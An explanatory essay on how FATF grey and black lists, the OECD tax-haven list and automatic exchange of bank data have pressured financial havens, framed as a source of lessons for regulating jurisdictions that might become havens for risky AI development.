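# Coordinated Pressure on Financial Havens, from the FATF Lists to the Global Minimum Tax, and Its Lessons for AI Havens

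## What financial havens sell, and who has tried to stop them

A financial haven is a jurisdiction that attracts foreign business by offering laxer rules, lower tax or more secrecy than the places where the business is actually done. Many havens are not independent countries. Jersey and the Cayman Islands answer to Britain, and Delaware is an American state. *Tax havens and the commercialisation of state sovereignty* (Palan, 2002) puts the number of havens at about seventy and describes most of them as booking centres for London, Tokyo and New York, meaning that people make deals in those cities and record them in the haven.

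Since 1989 the large economies have pressed havens to change their laws. They have published lists of offending countries, arranged for tax offices to swap bank data, and most recently agreed a 15 per cent minimum tax on large multinationals. Nussbaum (2023), a scholar of cybersecurity and homeland security, predicted in *Offshore* that AI developers who face strict rules at home will shop among jurisdictions much as the owners of hidden money do. An AI haven would be a jurisdiction that allowed AI work others forbid as too dangerous.

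### Low tax, secrecy and light supervision

In *History of tax havens*, the political economist Ronen Palan defines a haven as a place that deliberately writes laws to ease the transactions of people who do not live there. Without the requirement of intent, the definition would cover nearly every country. In the 1980s Vincent Belotsky, an official of the US tax authority, pointed out that the United States fitted the usual description because it charged no tax on the interest that foreigners earned from American banks. In the late 1990s the European Commission looked for special tax regimes among the EU's own member states and found 206. The difference between a haven and an ordinary country competing for investment is a matter of degree, which is one reason governments have quarrelled so much over who belongs on a list.

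A simple example of low tax is Luxembourg's law of 31 July 1929, which exempted holding companies (companies that exist only to own other companies) from income tax. An industrialist with factories in four countries could have all four pay dividends to a Luxembourg company, which would owe no income tax there on the money. In the same year, British judges ruled in a case about the Egyptian Delta Land and Investment Company that a company registered in London but with no activity in the United Kingdom owed no British tax. The ruling applied throughout the Empire. Bermuda and the Bahamas later built a business on it, and the Cayman Islands perfected the model in the 1970s.

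A secrecy jurisdiction is a haven whose main product is hiding who owns money or companies, whatever its tax rate. Switzerland is the classic case. Article 47 of the Swiss Banking Act of 1934 made it a crime to break bank secrecy, so a Zurich banker who told a French tax inspector whether a surgeon in Lyon had an account risked prison. Lawyers can also combine several such jurisdictions. In Nussbaum's illustration, a trust in Liechtenstein owns a company in Jersey, which controls companies in the Cayman Islands, which own a yacht registered in Panama and a flat in Miami. The beneficial owner, meaning the real person who owns or controls all this, is a Russian oligarch, and an investigator who starts from the flat needs information from several governments to identify him. Nussbaum adds that the United States also supplies secrecy, through companies in Delaware and trusts in South Dakota.

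The light supervision that havens sell can be traced to the Bank of England. According to Palan, the Bank seems to have accepted in September 1957 that a loan arranged by a London bank between a foreign lender and a foreign borrower did not take place in the United Kingdom for regulatory purposes. Since the loan was not treated as taking place anywhere else either, nobody supervised it. The resulting market, the Euromarket, spread to Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man in the early 1960s, and by 1964 the three big American banks had joined in. Shipping has a close parallel in flags of convenience, with owners registering their vessels in Panama or Liberia, where safety and labour rules cost them less.

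Most havens sell all three together. Eden and Kudrle describe the typical haven as having low or zero tax rates, secrecy laws, and few or no restrictions on financial transactions. By Palan's reading of Bank for International Settlements statistics, about half of all international banking assets and liabilities have passed through offshore centres since the early 1980s, and about a third of multinationals' foreign direct investment goes through havens. Those shares date from around 2009 and include lawful business, so they are a poor measure of abuse. Palan found no reliable figure for corporate tax avoidance.

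### Avoidance, evasion and laundering

The customers of a haven may be doing quite different things, and the law treats them differently.

The UK government's *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) defines tax avoidance as bending the rules to gain an advantage that Parliament never intended, within the letter of the law but against its spirit. Suppose a manufacturer sells a patent to its own subsidiary in a haven and then pays the subsidiary a royalty for using it. This moves profit from the home country, where the tax rate is 25 per cent, to the haven, where the rate is zero. Each step may be legal. Courts in most countries accept that taxpayers may reduce their tax by lawful means, according to a paper for the United Nations (2014) committee on tax, although many courts also interpret tax law so as to defeat transactions with no business purpose. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, objects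 in *Tax avoidance and tax evasion* that "avoidance" often sounds more lawful than it is, because nobody knows whether a complicated cross-border structure is legal until someone challenges it in court. The objection is strong for elaborate schemes but weaker for simple ones, such as a company that moves to a country with a lower rate and really does its work there.

Tax evasion is always illegal. The surgeon in Lyon evades tax if he leaves the interest on his Zurich account off his French return. Secrecy can be worth more to him than a low tax rate, because France taxes its residents on what they earn abroad. Even a tax-free account saves him no French tax if the French authorities know about it.

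Money laundering is the processing of criminal proceeds in order to legitimise them. Gambia's Financial Intelligence Unit gives this definition in its *FAQs*, taking it from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Teaching material from UNODC, the United Nations office on drugs and crime, describes three stages. A drug trafficker first places cash in the financial system, perhaps through a business that handles a lot of notes. He then layers it, moving it between accounts and companies, often across borders, until it can no longer be traced. Finally he integrates it, for example by buying a hotel with money that returns to him as a loan from a foreign company. Unlike the surgeon, who hides money he earned honestly, the trafficker wants his money to be seen, and may be glad to pay tax on the hotel's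 profits.

A single shell company in a secrecy jurisdiction can serve a manufacturer avoiding tax, a surgeon evading it and a trafficker laundering money, but governments built separate tools against these uses. FATF's lists target money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons. Automatic exchange, under which countries send bank-account data to the account holder's home country every year without being asked, targets evasion by individuals. The minimum tax targets avoidance by multinationals. A haven can therefore comply fully with one of these measures and still sell services that it doesn't cover.

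### Why small, well-run states take up the trade

Small jurisdictions become havens mostly because the fees are large relative to their population. Suppose an island of 30,000 people registers 100,000 foreign companies and charges each of them $500 a year. The fees come to $50 million, or nearly $1,700 per resident, while in a country of 60 million the same sum would be 83 cents per resident. The island also gives up very little, since the foreign companies never did any business there that it could have taxed. A large country that cut its rates to attract them would lose revenue from its own firms. Havens traditionally protected even their small domestic revenue by running two tax systems, taxing their own residents, sometimes heavily, while charging outsiders little or nothing. According to Palan, European Union rules have since ended that option for member states and their dependencies.

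Places have often become havens because they needed money. In the 1880s New Jersey was short of funds, and a New York corporate lawyer named Dill persuaded the governor to loosen the state's company law and collect a franchise tax from firms that moved their headquarters there. Delaware copied the idea at the end of the century. Some Swiss cantons followed from the 1920s, led by Zug, which was then poor. Dainoff, in *Outlaw Heaven*, sees the same logic in modern havens, where places without the natural resources or population for ordinary development can still write laws, and bank secrecy becomes their "virtual resource".

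Palan calls this the commercialisation of state sovereignty. A state has the sole right to make law on its territory, and a haven rents that right to foreigners. He traces the trade to lawyers' and policymakers' attempts to fit separate national legal systems onto an economy that was fast becoming one market, and disputes the common view that high post-war taxes created it. If he is right, lower taxes in the large countries would not make havens disappear, because one market would still span many legal systems.

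*Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (Dharmapala and Hines, 2006) classed roughly 15 per cent of countries as havens and found that they tended to be small, affluent and much better governed than other countries. For a typical country with fewer than a million people, the likelihood of being a haven rose from 24 to 63 per cent as the quality of government rose from Brazil's level to Portugal's. The likely reason is that depositors who hide money from one government have to trust another not to seize it, and trust its courts if the bank cheats them. A comparison across countries cannot fully settle whether good government came before haven status, since rich foreign clients may also push a haven to keep its courts in order. When havens later came under pressure, a competent government could pass the laws that outsiders demanded and also work out how little of them it needed to apply.

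The trade is not always lucrative. Norfolk Island, an Australian territory, became the first Pacific haven in 1966, and Vanuatu, Nauru, the Cook Islands, Tonga, Samoa and the Marshall Islands followed over the next decades. The political scientist Jason Sharman, whom Palan quotes, observed that they copied the legislation of whichever haven was leading at the time, then competed so fiercely that they often earned "only the thinnest of margins". A haven that earns so little would lose less than the Cayman Islands by giving up the trade, but it also has less money to spend on the regulators that outsiders ask for.

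### Who applies the pressure

The pressure comes from a few international groups with overlapping membership. The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States; the G20 adds other large economies, among them China, India and Brazil. Neither has its own enforcement staff, so both delegate the work. The G7 created FATF with the European Commission and eight other countries, including Luxembourg and Switzerland (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*). FATF was founded in 1989 and took on terrorist financing in 2001, according to *How Does Money Laundering Work?*, a guide from the training firm Learn Signal. FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in the network it now reaches through its regional partners. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly rich countries,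 does similar work on tax. It convenes the Inclusive Framework, where countries outside the OECD also negotiate tax rules. The framework had 147 members when the OECD issued *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*. The European Union is the only one of these bodies that can bind its members by law.

- **1989:** The G7 creates FATF to fight money laundering.
- **1998:** The OECD publishes *Harmful Tax Competition*, which sets criteria for identifying tax havens; Luxembourg and Switzerland abstain from approving it.
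- **2000:** The OECD follows up with a common approach to restraining harmful tax practices.
- **2009:** G20 leaders, meeting in London during the financial crisis, give a section of their communiqué to tax havens.
- **2014:** The OECD adopts a common standard for the automatic exchange of bank data.
- **October 2021:** The Inclusive Framework agrees on a two-pillar tax deal, which includes the 15 per cent minimum tax.
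- **January 2026:** The Inclusive Framework exempts US-parented groups from the top-up taxes that a country levies on profits earned elsewhere; each country may still top up the tax on profits that those groups earn on its own soil.
- **October 2026:** FATF takes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco off its grey list, the public list of countries under increased monitoring.

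Progress has been uneven. After 1998 the OECD recommended that governments draw up a list of "Uncooperative Tax Havens", but the new Bush administration soon withdrew American support for the campaign. Palan thought the OECD poorly equipped for the job because several of its own members, including Switzerland, Ireland and the Benelux countries, are regarded as havens themselves. The goals also changed. In a 2001 report on its project, the OECD said it did not want to tell any country what its tax rate should be. Under the 2021 deal a country may still charge 5 per cent, but other governments can collect the difference up to 15 per cent.

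The American exemption took effect for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals from most Pillar Two* (2026) notes that negotiators granted it in recognition of the United States' own minimum tax rules. The United States is still subject to FATF evaluation, however. According to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, FATF adopted evaluations of Mexico and the United States at its October 2026 meeting, due for publication in December.

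### Legal sovereignty and policy autonomy

Havens often answer this pressure by appealing to their sovereignty, which can mean at least two things. The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguishes international legal sovereignty, which is recognition by other states, from what he calls Westphalian sovereignty, which is freedom from outside control over how a state governs itself. He argues in *Sovereignty* that political leaders have usually honoured the principle of recognition but have repeatedly broken the principle of non-interference.

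Recognition and autonomy do not always go together. Every member of the European Union is fully recognised, yet each has accepted a court and a voting system that can overrule it. Taiwan runs its own affairs and trades worldwide, though few governments recognise it. Sometimes a state gives up some autonomy to gain recognition. Krasner (2013) notes in *Recognition: organized hypocrisy once again* that the great powers recognised the Ottoman Empire's successor states, from Greece in 1832 to Turkey in 1923, on condition that they protect minorities, a matter most of the new states would rather have decided for themselves.

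For havens, it helps to draw the line slightly differently. Legal sovereignty is recognition as an independent state with the formal right to make its own laws. Policy autonomy is the practical ability to choose a law that powerful outsiders dislike and live with the result. Policy autonomy is a wider term than Krasner's, because a state can lose it even when no outsider claims authority over that state. FATF cannot repeal a law in Vanuatu. Grey-listing a country does not formally restrict payments, as Lagarda and Verastegui stress, but foreign banks may cut their dealings with the country, and its parliament votes with that in mind.

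A territory can also be a financial haven without being sovereign. Jersey and the Cayman Islands control enough of their own company and banking law to sell its use, although the British government could overrule them. Vanuatu is a UN member state with no government above it to overrule or protect it, so it is legally freer but more exposed to a foreign bank's decision to close an account.

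## How FATF puts a country on its lists

FATF puts pressure on a country by publishing its name, normally only after a peer review, a one-year grace period and a written plan to fix the problems. The rules for each step determine which havens come under pressure and how they can end it.

FATF's first public list, kept in the early 2000s, named countries it considered non-cooperative. It was separate from the OECD's list of uncooperative tax havens. In contrast, a country gets onto today's grey list by promising to cooperate.

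### The peer review

FATF's standards are 40 Recommendations on the laws and institutions a country should have. Under Recommendation 10, for example, banks have to check who their customers are, including who really owns a company that opens an account. Other Recommendations cover courts, company registers, casinos and estate agents.

FATF tests countries against these standards through mutual evaluations. A team of experts, mostly officials from other countries, studies the laws and visits the country, which has to prove that its system works. The team rates the laws against each Recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. It also rates the system's effectiveness on 11 outcomes, such as whether prosecutors pursue money launderers, as high, substantial, moderate or low. A haven that copies a model statute but never prosecutes anyone can score well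 on its laws and badly on effectiveness.

FATF has only 40 members, so regional bodies evaluate most countries. GIABA (2026), part of the West African bloc ECOWAS, evaluates countries in its region, and MONEYVAL covers Bulgaria and Monaco. FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* commits the regional bodies, in principle, to the same or similar methods. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank also lead a few evaluations, including the IMF-led evaluation of Austria that FATF (2026) adopted in February. FATF runs the listing process, whichever body did the evaluation.

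A fifth round of evaluations began in 2024. FATF schedules countries by the time since their last evaluation, their level of risk, and the size of their economy and financial sector. The round runs on a six-year cycle, according to FATF (2022), and a country has three years after its evaluation to deal with the faults found. Countries with the worst results have much less time.

### The marks that lead to a referral

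Most countries go into some form of follow-up after their evaluation. A country with good marks reports on its own progress after three years. A country that is non-compliant with even one Recommendation, or gets a low mark on even one outcome, goes into enhanced follow-up, where outside experts check its report.

The worst performers go to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF committee that manages the lists. The October 2024 text of FATF's procedures, which FATF amended again in June 2026, refers a country to the group if it meets any one of these tests:

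- It is non-compliant or only partially compliant with 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations.
- It has such a mark on three or more of six Recommendations that FATF singles out. These cover the crime of money laundering, the crime of financing terrorism, the freezing of terrorists' assets, customer checks, record-keeping and the reporting of suspicious transactions.
- It has a low or moderate mark on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, and at least two of those marks are low.
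- It has a low mark on six or more outcomes.

FATF would refer an island that falls short on only eight Recommendations if three of them are the ones on customer checks, record-keeping and suspicious transactions. An island that falls short on 14, with two among the six, would not be referred for its laws alone, though its record in practice might still get it referred.

Poor countries easily meet these tests for referral. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said at an October 2026 press conference that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the least developed countries had received a low mark, The Tribune reported. That is an average of about nine out of 11 outcomes per country, and six are enough for a referral.

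A country can also reach the review group without a bad evaluation. Any delegation may nominate a country it knows to be a serious risk, or one that has weakened its laws since its last evaluation. If the plenary (the full meeting of members, held three times a year) agrees, that country gets no observation year. Countries that refuse to take part in FATF or a regional body, or to let their evaluation be published in good time, are also subject to review.

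### Who is reviewed first

So many countries qualify that FATF needs a way to choose among them. The procedures that FATF (2022) first published for the new round had one filter, a minimum of $5 billion in financial-sector assets before the group would actively review a country.

In October 2024 FATF replaced this with three criteria, and a country has to meet at least one. It must be a FATF member, be classed as high-income by the World Bank (unless its financial sector has two or fewer banks), or have more than $10 billion of broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits. Other countries stay in what FATF calls the pool, where the regional body follows their progress, but FATF can still take a country out for review at any time.

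This changes which havens get reviewed. A rich island with five banks and $3 billion of broad money fell below the old filter and now goes straight to review, while a poor island with $7 billion used to qualify and now waits. Broad money is also an odd measure of a haven's size, because it normally includes only residents' deposits. Foreign clients could hold billions in a poor haven's banks without bringing it near the threshold.

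FATF (2024) announced that it would not give the least developed countries priority for review unless it agreed that they posed a significant risk. Under its procedures, however, a least developed country with more than $10 billion of broad money goes into the review pool unless the review group reaches consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk. Because FATF works by consensus, a single dissenting delegation could keep such a country out of review under the announcement's wording, but could keep it in the pool under the procedures' wording. If FATF follows its procedures to the letter, the exemption is weaker than the announcement suggested. A least developed country that does go under review normally gets two years of observation, while others get one.

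FATF expected the new criteria to halve the number of low-capacity countries it lists in this round. IFC Review's *FATF Financial Action Task Force to halve number of countries*, citing Bloomberg, links the change to complaints that FATF had been too tough on emerging markets and too lenient on its powerful members. A recent FATF report had named the United States, Australia and Switzerland for failing to regulate casinos, lawyers and estate agents adequately.

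### From the observation year to a listing

A referred country gets a 12-month observation period before it can be publicly listed. During this period, it works through a roadmap of "key recommended actions" from its evaluation. A regional panel of the review group, called a joint group, then judges whether the country has addressed each action fully, largely, partly or not at all. If the country has at least largely addressed every action, it leaves the process without being publicly listed.

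Otherwise the joint group draws up a revised roadmap with deadlines, which FATF calls an action plan in its public statements. FATF asks the government for a high-level political commitment to the plan. Once the plenary adopts the plan, the country goes on the grey list.

Countries must meet a high bar to avoid being listed at this point. FATF adopted Kuwait's evaluation in June 2024. By February 2026 Kuwait had made significant progress on the great majority of the recommended actions, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). FATF still listed it, with only three items left for its action plan: better outreach to estate agents and to dealers in precious metals and stones, an accurate register of beneficial owners, and more investigations of cash crossing the border.

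FATF moves more slowly once a country is on the list. The country usually reports at every second plenary, or at every plenary if it has missed the deadlines for most of its items. About a year after the commitment, the review group may find too little progress because most items are overdue or the government has stopped cooperating. FATF then calls on other governments to have their banks apply closer checks, which puts the country on the black list. If nothing improves, FATF may call for countermeasures.

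By February 2026 every deadline had expired for Bulgaria, Cameroon, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Haiti and Monaco, and all five were still on the grey list. Haiti had been there since June 2021 and had seven items outstanding, though FATF credited its government for its efforts during a security crisis. Myanmar, by contrast, was put on the black list in October 2022 after missing a deadline. The procedures allow both results, since the group "may", but does not have to, conclude that progress is insufficient.

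Every public statement requires the consensus of the plenary. If the joint group cannot agree on a country and delegations are still divided when the plenary meets, the existing status or text stands. A country's supporters can use this rule to keep it off a list, but removing it from one is harder. Japan pressed for Myanmar's removal from the blacklist ahead of the October 2026 meeting, according to *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026), but Myanmar stayed on it.

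### What FATF asks of banks

The two lists differ a great deal in what they demand, and the black list itself has two levels.

| Status | What FATF asks for | Countries on 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | Governments and banks take FATF's findings into account when they judge risk; no enhanced checks | 18 |
| Black list, enhanced checks | Banks apply enhanced due diligence in proportion to the risk | Myanmar |
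| Black list, countermeasures | Governments also restrict financial links with the country | Iran, North Korea |

FATF says it does not call for enhanced due diligence (closer checks on a customer, the source of the money and the purpose of a payment) for grey-listed countries. It also says that its standards do not provide for de-risking, or cutting off whole classes of customers, and that governments should protect remittances and humanitarian aid. A bank in Frankfurt that handles a payment from a Kenyan tea exporter has no new duty under the FATF standard just because Kenya is on the grey list. If the exporter were in Myanmar, the bank would have to check the payment more closely, but it could still process it.

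Countermeasures go further. FATF calls on governments to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, close those banks' local branches and subsidiaries, and limit business with North Korean persons. A correspondent bank is a large bank that holds accounts for foreign banks and links them to the world's payment system, so a bank without one can hardly send money abroad. For Iran, FATF leaves more to each government, urging "effective countermeasures" and giving restrictions on branches and representative offices of Iranian financial institutions as an example. FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, reports that FATF will consider suspending the countermeasures if Iran ratifies and properly implements two United Nations conventions, on organised crime and on the financing of terrorism.

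FATF's lists do not bind banks directly. FATF makes requests to governments, and each government turns them into its own rules. In the United States, a bank's duties come from domestic law and sanctions (National Law Review, 2026), and American rules ban certain accounts for Iranian and North Korean institutions regardless of what FATF decides. When India's central bank passed on the October lists, it noted that they do not stop firms from doing legitimate business with the countries named (Business Standard, *FATF takes four countries off grey list, retains Myanmar on high-risk list*, 2026).

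National regulators can give the grey list more weight than FATF does. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026) encourages firms to include the grey list in their risk assessments of clients and transactions, even though FATF does not call for enhanced checks. A compliance officer in Nassau who reads this has good reason to ask a Kenyan client a few more questions, and if the client is small, turning it away may be cheaper. The list therefore gives firms a reason to turn clients away, although FATF asks banks not to do so wholesale. Market enforcement, the claim that a listing works because banks and investors pull back without any state imposing a sanction, depends on thousands of these decisions.

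### The lists on 30 October 2026

The grey list had 20 countries at the start of 2026. FATF added Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February. In June it added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq, and removed Algeria and Namibia, leaving the 22 countries named in the June edition of its *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). At its October meeting, FATF removed four countries and added none.

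The 18 that remain are Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, the British Virgin Islands and Yemen. The black list did not change, but FATF warned that it will consider countermeasures against Myanmar unless it sees further progress by February 2027, and "next steps" on Vietnam if there is no tangible improvement by then.

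Six countries left the grey list during 2026, after very different lengths of time.

| Country | Committed to an action plan | Removed | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | October 2024 | June 2026 | 20 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | October 2024 | October 2026 | 24 |
| Monaco | June 2024 | October 2026 | 28 |
| Namibia | February 2024 | June 2026 | 28 |
| Bulgaria | October 2023 | October 2026 | 36 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | October 2022 | October 2026 | 48 |

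FATF's outcomes statement, as relayed in The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026), said that all four countries that left the grey list in October had completed their plans "within agreed timeframes". This is hard to reconcile with FATF's February statements that all deadlines had expired for three of them, Bulgaria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. Either FATF agreed new dates afterwards or the phrase is standard wording. In practice, a government that keeps working on its plan seems able to miss deadlines without being moved to the black list.

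### Côte d'Ivoire from listing to removal

Côte d'Ivoire went through the process without those delays. FATF put it on the grey list on 25 October 2024, when the government committed to an action plan with FATF and GIABA. The plan covered supervision of financial institutions, access to information on who owns companies, police use of financial intelligence, and investigations and prosecutions.

By February 2026 most of this was in place. FATF found that the country had improved its supervision of banks and non-bank businesses, and that investigations and prosecutions for terrorist financing had risen. The financial intelligence unit, which analyses banks' reports of suspicious transactions, was also passing more useful material to investigators. The country still needed a sustained increase in investigations and prosecutions of different types of money laundering.

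On 19 June 2026 FATF determined that Côte d'Ivoire had substantially completed its plan, which allowed an on-site visit to go ahead. Under the procedures, at least five people from the joint group make the visit, which normally lasts two days. They meet the authorities, private firms and a minister or someone of equivalent rank, and check that the reforms are in force and that the government intends to keep them. Two days is too short to test a country's banks from scratch, so the visitors mainly confirm what they have already learned from the country's progress reports.

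The visit went well, and FATF removed Côte d'Ivoire on 30 October 2026, two years and five days after listing it. Removal may ease some of the extra scrutiny from foreign banks, but it does not guarantee lower borrowing costs or more foreign capital (allAfrica, 2026). The country will keep working with GIABA to maintain its reforms.

The plan required more supervision and prosecutions. None of its published items required a fall in money laundering itself, which would be very hard to measure. FATF can therefore show that the Ivorian state is doing more against laundering than in 2024, but it has no comparable evidence on whether less dirty money now passes through Abidjan.

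## From the OECD's tax-haven list to automatic exchange of bank data

While FATF pursued laundered money, the OECD ran a campaign about tax. It started in 1996, when G7 leaders meeting in Lyon asked the OECD for measures against "harmful tax competition". By 2002 the OECD had given up most of what it first wanted and was asking havens only to answer questions about named taxpayers. Bulk sharing of bank data began after the United States passed a law in 2010 that threatened foreign banks, rather than their governments, with a tax.

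### The list of 35 havens

The OECD's 1998 report defined a tax haven as a place that charged little or no tax on income from finance and other services that move easily across borders, and that met at least one of three other criteria: it refused to exchange information with foreign tax authorities, kept its tax rules obscure, or let foreigners set up companies that did nothing there. An island with no income tax could therefore count as a haven for registering such companies, even if it cooperated fully with foreign tax authorities.

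The OECD examined 47 jurisdictions and cleared six. Another six, Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Cyprus, Malta, Mauritius and San Marino, promised reforms in advance, and the OECD left them off the list it published in *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* (2000), which left 35 on it. Bermuda used its absence from the list as a selling point, according to Sullivan's *Lessons From the Last War on Tax Havens* (2007), a review of Sharman's book *Havens in a Storm*.

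The 35 had until 31 July 2001 to promise to end their harmful practices by the end of 2005. Any that refused would go on a further list of "uncooperative" havens, against which OECD members could take what the OECD called defensive measures. Members could tax payments to a listed haven, refuse it a tax treaty, audit its customers more often, or stop their own firms from deducting what they paid there. If a French company taxed at 30 per cent could no longer deduct a €1 million fee to a consultancy in Vanuatu, it would owe €300,000 more in tax. But each member could choose which measures to use, if any.

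### The demand for a level playing field

The listed havens organised quickly. Caribbean governments discussed a response in July 2000, and Commonwealth finance ministers did the same in September, because 25 of the listed places were current or former British colonies. In March 2001 the havens set up the International Tax and Investment Organization to lobby against the project.

The havens complained most effectively about the OECD's own members. The OECD had found 47 special tax regimes inside member countries, including Ireland's International Financial Services Centre, Belgium's co-ordination centres and Switzerland's rules for administrative companies. It called these only "potentially harmful" and had not yet decided which were harmful. It had also put off judging the holding-company regimes of 13 members, among them Switzerland and Luxembourg. Members had until April 2003 to fix their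 regimes, while the havens faced sanctions from July 2001. Switzerland and Luxembourg had abstained and so had promised nothing.

The havens also had a commercial reason to insist on equal treatment. Suppose the Bahamas opened its bank records and Switzerland did not. An American with a secret account in Nassau could move it to Zurich, and the Bahamas would lose the fees while the United States collected no additional tax. Every haven therefore did better by waiting for its competitors to move first.

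Sharman argues that the havens won because they kept the dispute to public argument. The OECD had no means of coercion and relied on its reputation as an impartial body of experts, which the charge of hypocrisy damaged. As one official put it, "The OECD doesn't have any aircraft carriers." The havens also depended on their reputations, because depositors avoid places they associate with crime, and a few officials told Sharman that reputation was their most important asset. This explains why six havens made promises before the list came out, even though it carried no sanctions.

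### The United States changes sides

Under President Clinton, the US Treasury had led the campaign. Its February 2000 budget proposed laws requiring taxpayers to report payments to havens and denying them credit for taxes on haven income. President Bush's Treasury secretary, Paul O'Neill, still signed a G7 statement supporting the campaign in February 2001. Then a new lobby group, the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, persuaded conservatives in Congress to write to him in protest. The Congressional Black Caucus also wrote, concerned about the Caribbean economies. On 10 May O'Neill announced that the United States would not support the project as it stood. He wrote in the Washington Times that he was troubled by the "premise that low tax rates are somehow suspect" (The Royal Gazette, *Row erupts over OECD hit list*). The EU's tax commissioner, Frits Bolkestein, publicly regretted the decision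 (Taylor 2001).

O'Neill did want other countries' help in catching Americans who evaded tax. In July 2001 he told senators, in *Statement of Paul H. O'Neill Before the Senate Committee On Governmental Affairs*, that the OECD should concentrate on getting specific information from other governments on request. He also had a good technical objection to the test for empty companies. The OECD had struggled to define "no substantial activities" and instead tested whether a haven kept its low taxes for foreigners, so an island that taxed only its residents would fail but one that taxed nobody would pass.

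American negotiators, with support from some other members, won three changes:

- The OECD would no longer call a haven uncooperative for hosting companies with no real activity. A haven only had to promise transparency and exchange of information.
- Sanctions would not apply to havens any earlier than to OECD members with similar faults.
- Havens had more time to make their promises, first until November 2001 and finally until 28 February 2002.

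The OECD published the revised terms in November 2001, and Belgium and Portugal also abstained from these. By then 11 havens had committed themselves, according to *OECD report on tax havens released* (2001), a notice from New Zealand's Inland Revenue. By April 2002 there were 31 commitments, which Makhlouf (2002), in *The OECD List of Unco-operative Tax Havens*, called the real success of the project so far. Only seven havens remained on the uncooperative list: Andorra, Liechtenstein, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Monaco, Nauru and Vanuatu.

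Most of the havens' promises to reform were conditional. Under what became known as the Isle of Man clause, a haven did not have to carry out its reforms until every other listed haven and every OECD member, including Switzerland and Luxembourg, had accepted the same terms. In 2003 the condition grew to cover competitors such as Hong Kong and Singapore. *Level Playing Field* (2003), from the Bahamas Financial Services Board, describes the country's promise as a "conditional commitment". Sharman concluded that the havens "were in effect not committed to anything". Havens had reason to fear losing business to places that had not reformed, but the clause let any one holdout excuse all the others, and two of the most likely holdouts, Switzerland and Luxembourg, were OECD members.

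Sharman considers the lobbyists in Washington pivotal to this outcome. Sullivan blames the clause instead, and doubts that O'Neill's intervention did much harm, since it gave a scattered project a clear aim. The two explanations are compatible, because the OECD's threat of sanctions lost its force once the United States had objected, and without that threat the OECD could hardly refuse conditional promises. The OECD never used the defensive measures, and later said it had no intention of doing so. By August 2007 only Andorra, Liechtenstein and Monaco remained on the list (Zagaris (2007), in *OECD Removes Liberia and Marshall Islands From Noncooperative List*). Meanwhile, non-bank deposits in Cayman banks had tripled.

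### Twelve treaties in 2009

The financial crisis revived the campaign because governments that had just rescued their banks needed revenue and voters were angry about hidden wealth. In the weeks before the April 2009 G20 summit in London, one financial centre after another, including Switzerland and Luxembourg, announced that it would accept the OECD standard on exchange of information.

On the day of the summit, 2 April, the OECD published a new list in three parts. It put countries that had substantially implemented the standard in the top group and those that had only promised to do so in the middle. The bottom group, which had not promised, consisted of Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay. All four had made the promise by 7 April, which left the bottom group empty. On 27 May the OECD also took Andorra, Liechtenstein and Monaco off the old uncooperative list, citing their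 "recent political commitments".

A country in the middle group could move up by signing 12 agreements to exchange tax information. This was a low bar, since the OECD alone had 30 members and a haven could choose its partners. Agreements with Greenland and the Faroe Islands counted, so a haven could reach 12 without signing with the countries where most of its clients lived.

Still, the same havens that had resisted for years gave way within a few weeks. Tyrala (2020) argues that the contest over offshore finance was always about the interests of powerful states, not the "power of the weak", and the events of 2009 fit that view. They don't refute Sharman, however, because the middle group also included Switzerland, Luxembourg, Austria and Belgium. The havens lost their best argument because the large countries had finally put their own neighbours on the list.

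### Why a request needs a name

All these agreements provided for exchange on request. If a French tax inspector suspects that the surgeon in Lyon has an account in Zurich, she writes to the Swiss authorities, who check that the request is valid, obtain the records from the bank and send them to France. She must already know whom to ask about. The agreement between the United States and the Bahamas, for instance, required a request to give the taxpayer's name, the period, the likely location of the records, and reasons for thinking them relevant.

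Under an agreement to exchange information only on request, the surgeon is safe as long as nobody suspects him. O'Neill himself told the senators about a Cayman bank run by John Mathewson. It had more than 1,000 depositors, over 95 per cent of them American, and over $150 million in accounts when it closed in 1995. The US tax authority, the IRS, won convictions against more than 20 clients because Mathewson cooperated with investigators. An agreement on request would have helped the IRS confirm its suspicions about a depositor it could already name, but it would not have produced the client list.

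The agreements were also slow to negotiate. Sullivan calculated that a full network between the 30 OECD members and 33 committed havens would have required 990 agreements, and by 2007 about 15 existed.

Under automatic exchange, France receives data on a French surgeon's Swiss bank account without first having to suspect him. The bank asks him where he is resident for tax and checks his answer against its own records. Once a year it reports his name, tax number, balance and income to the Swiss tax authority, which sends them to France with the data on other French residents who hold Swiss accounts. The French tax office then compares the data with his tax return.

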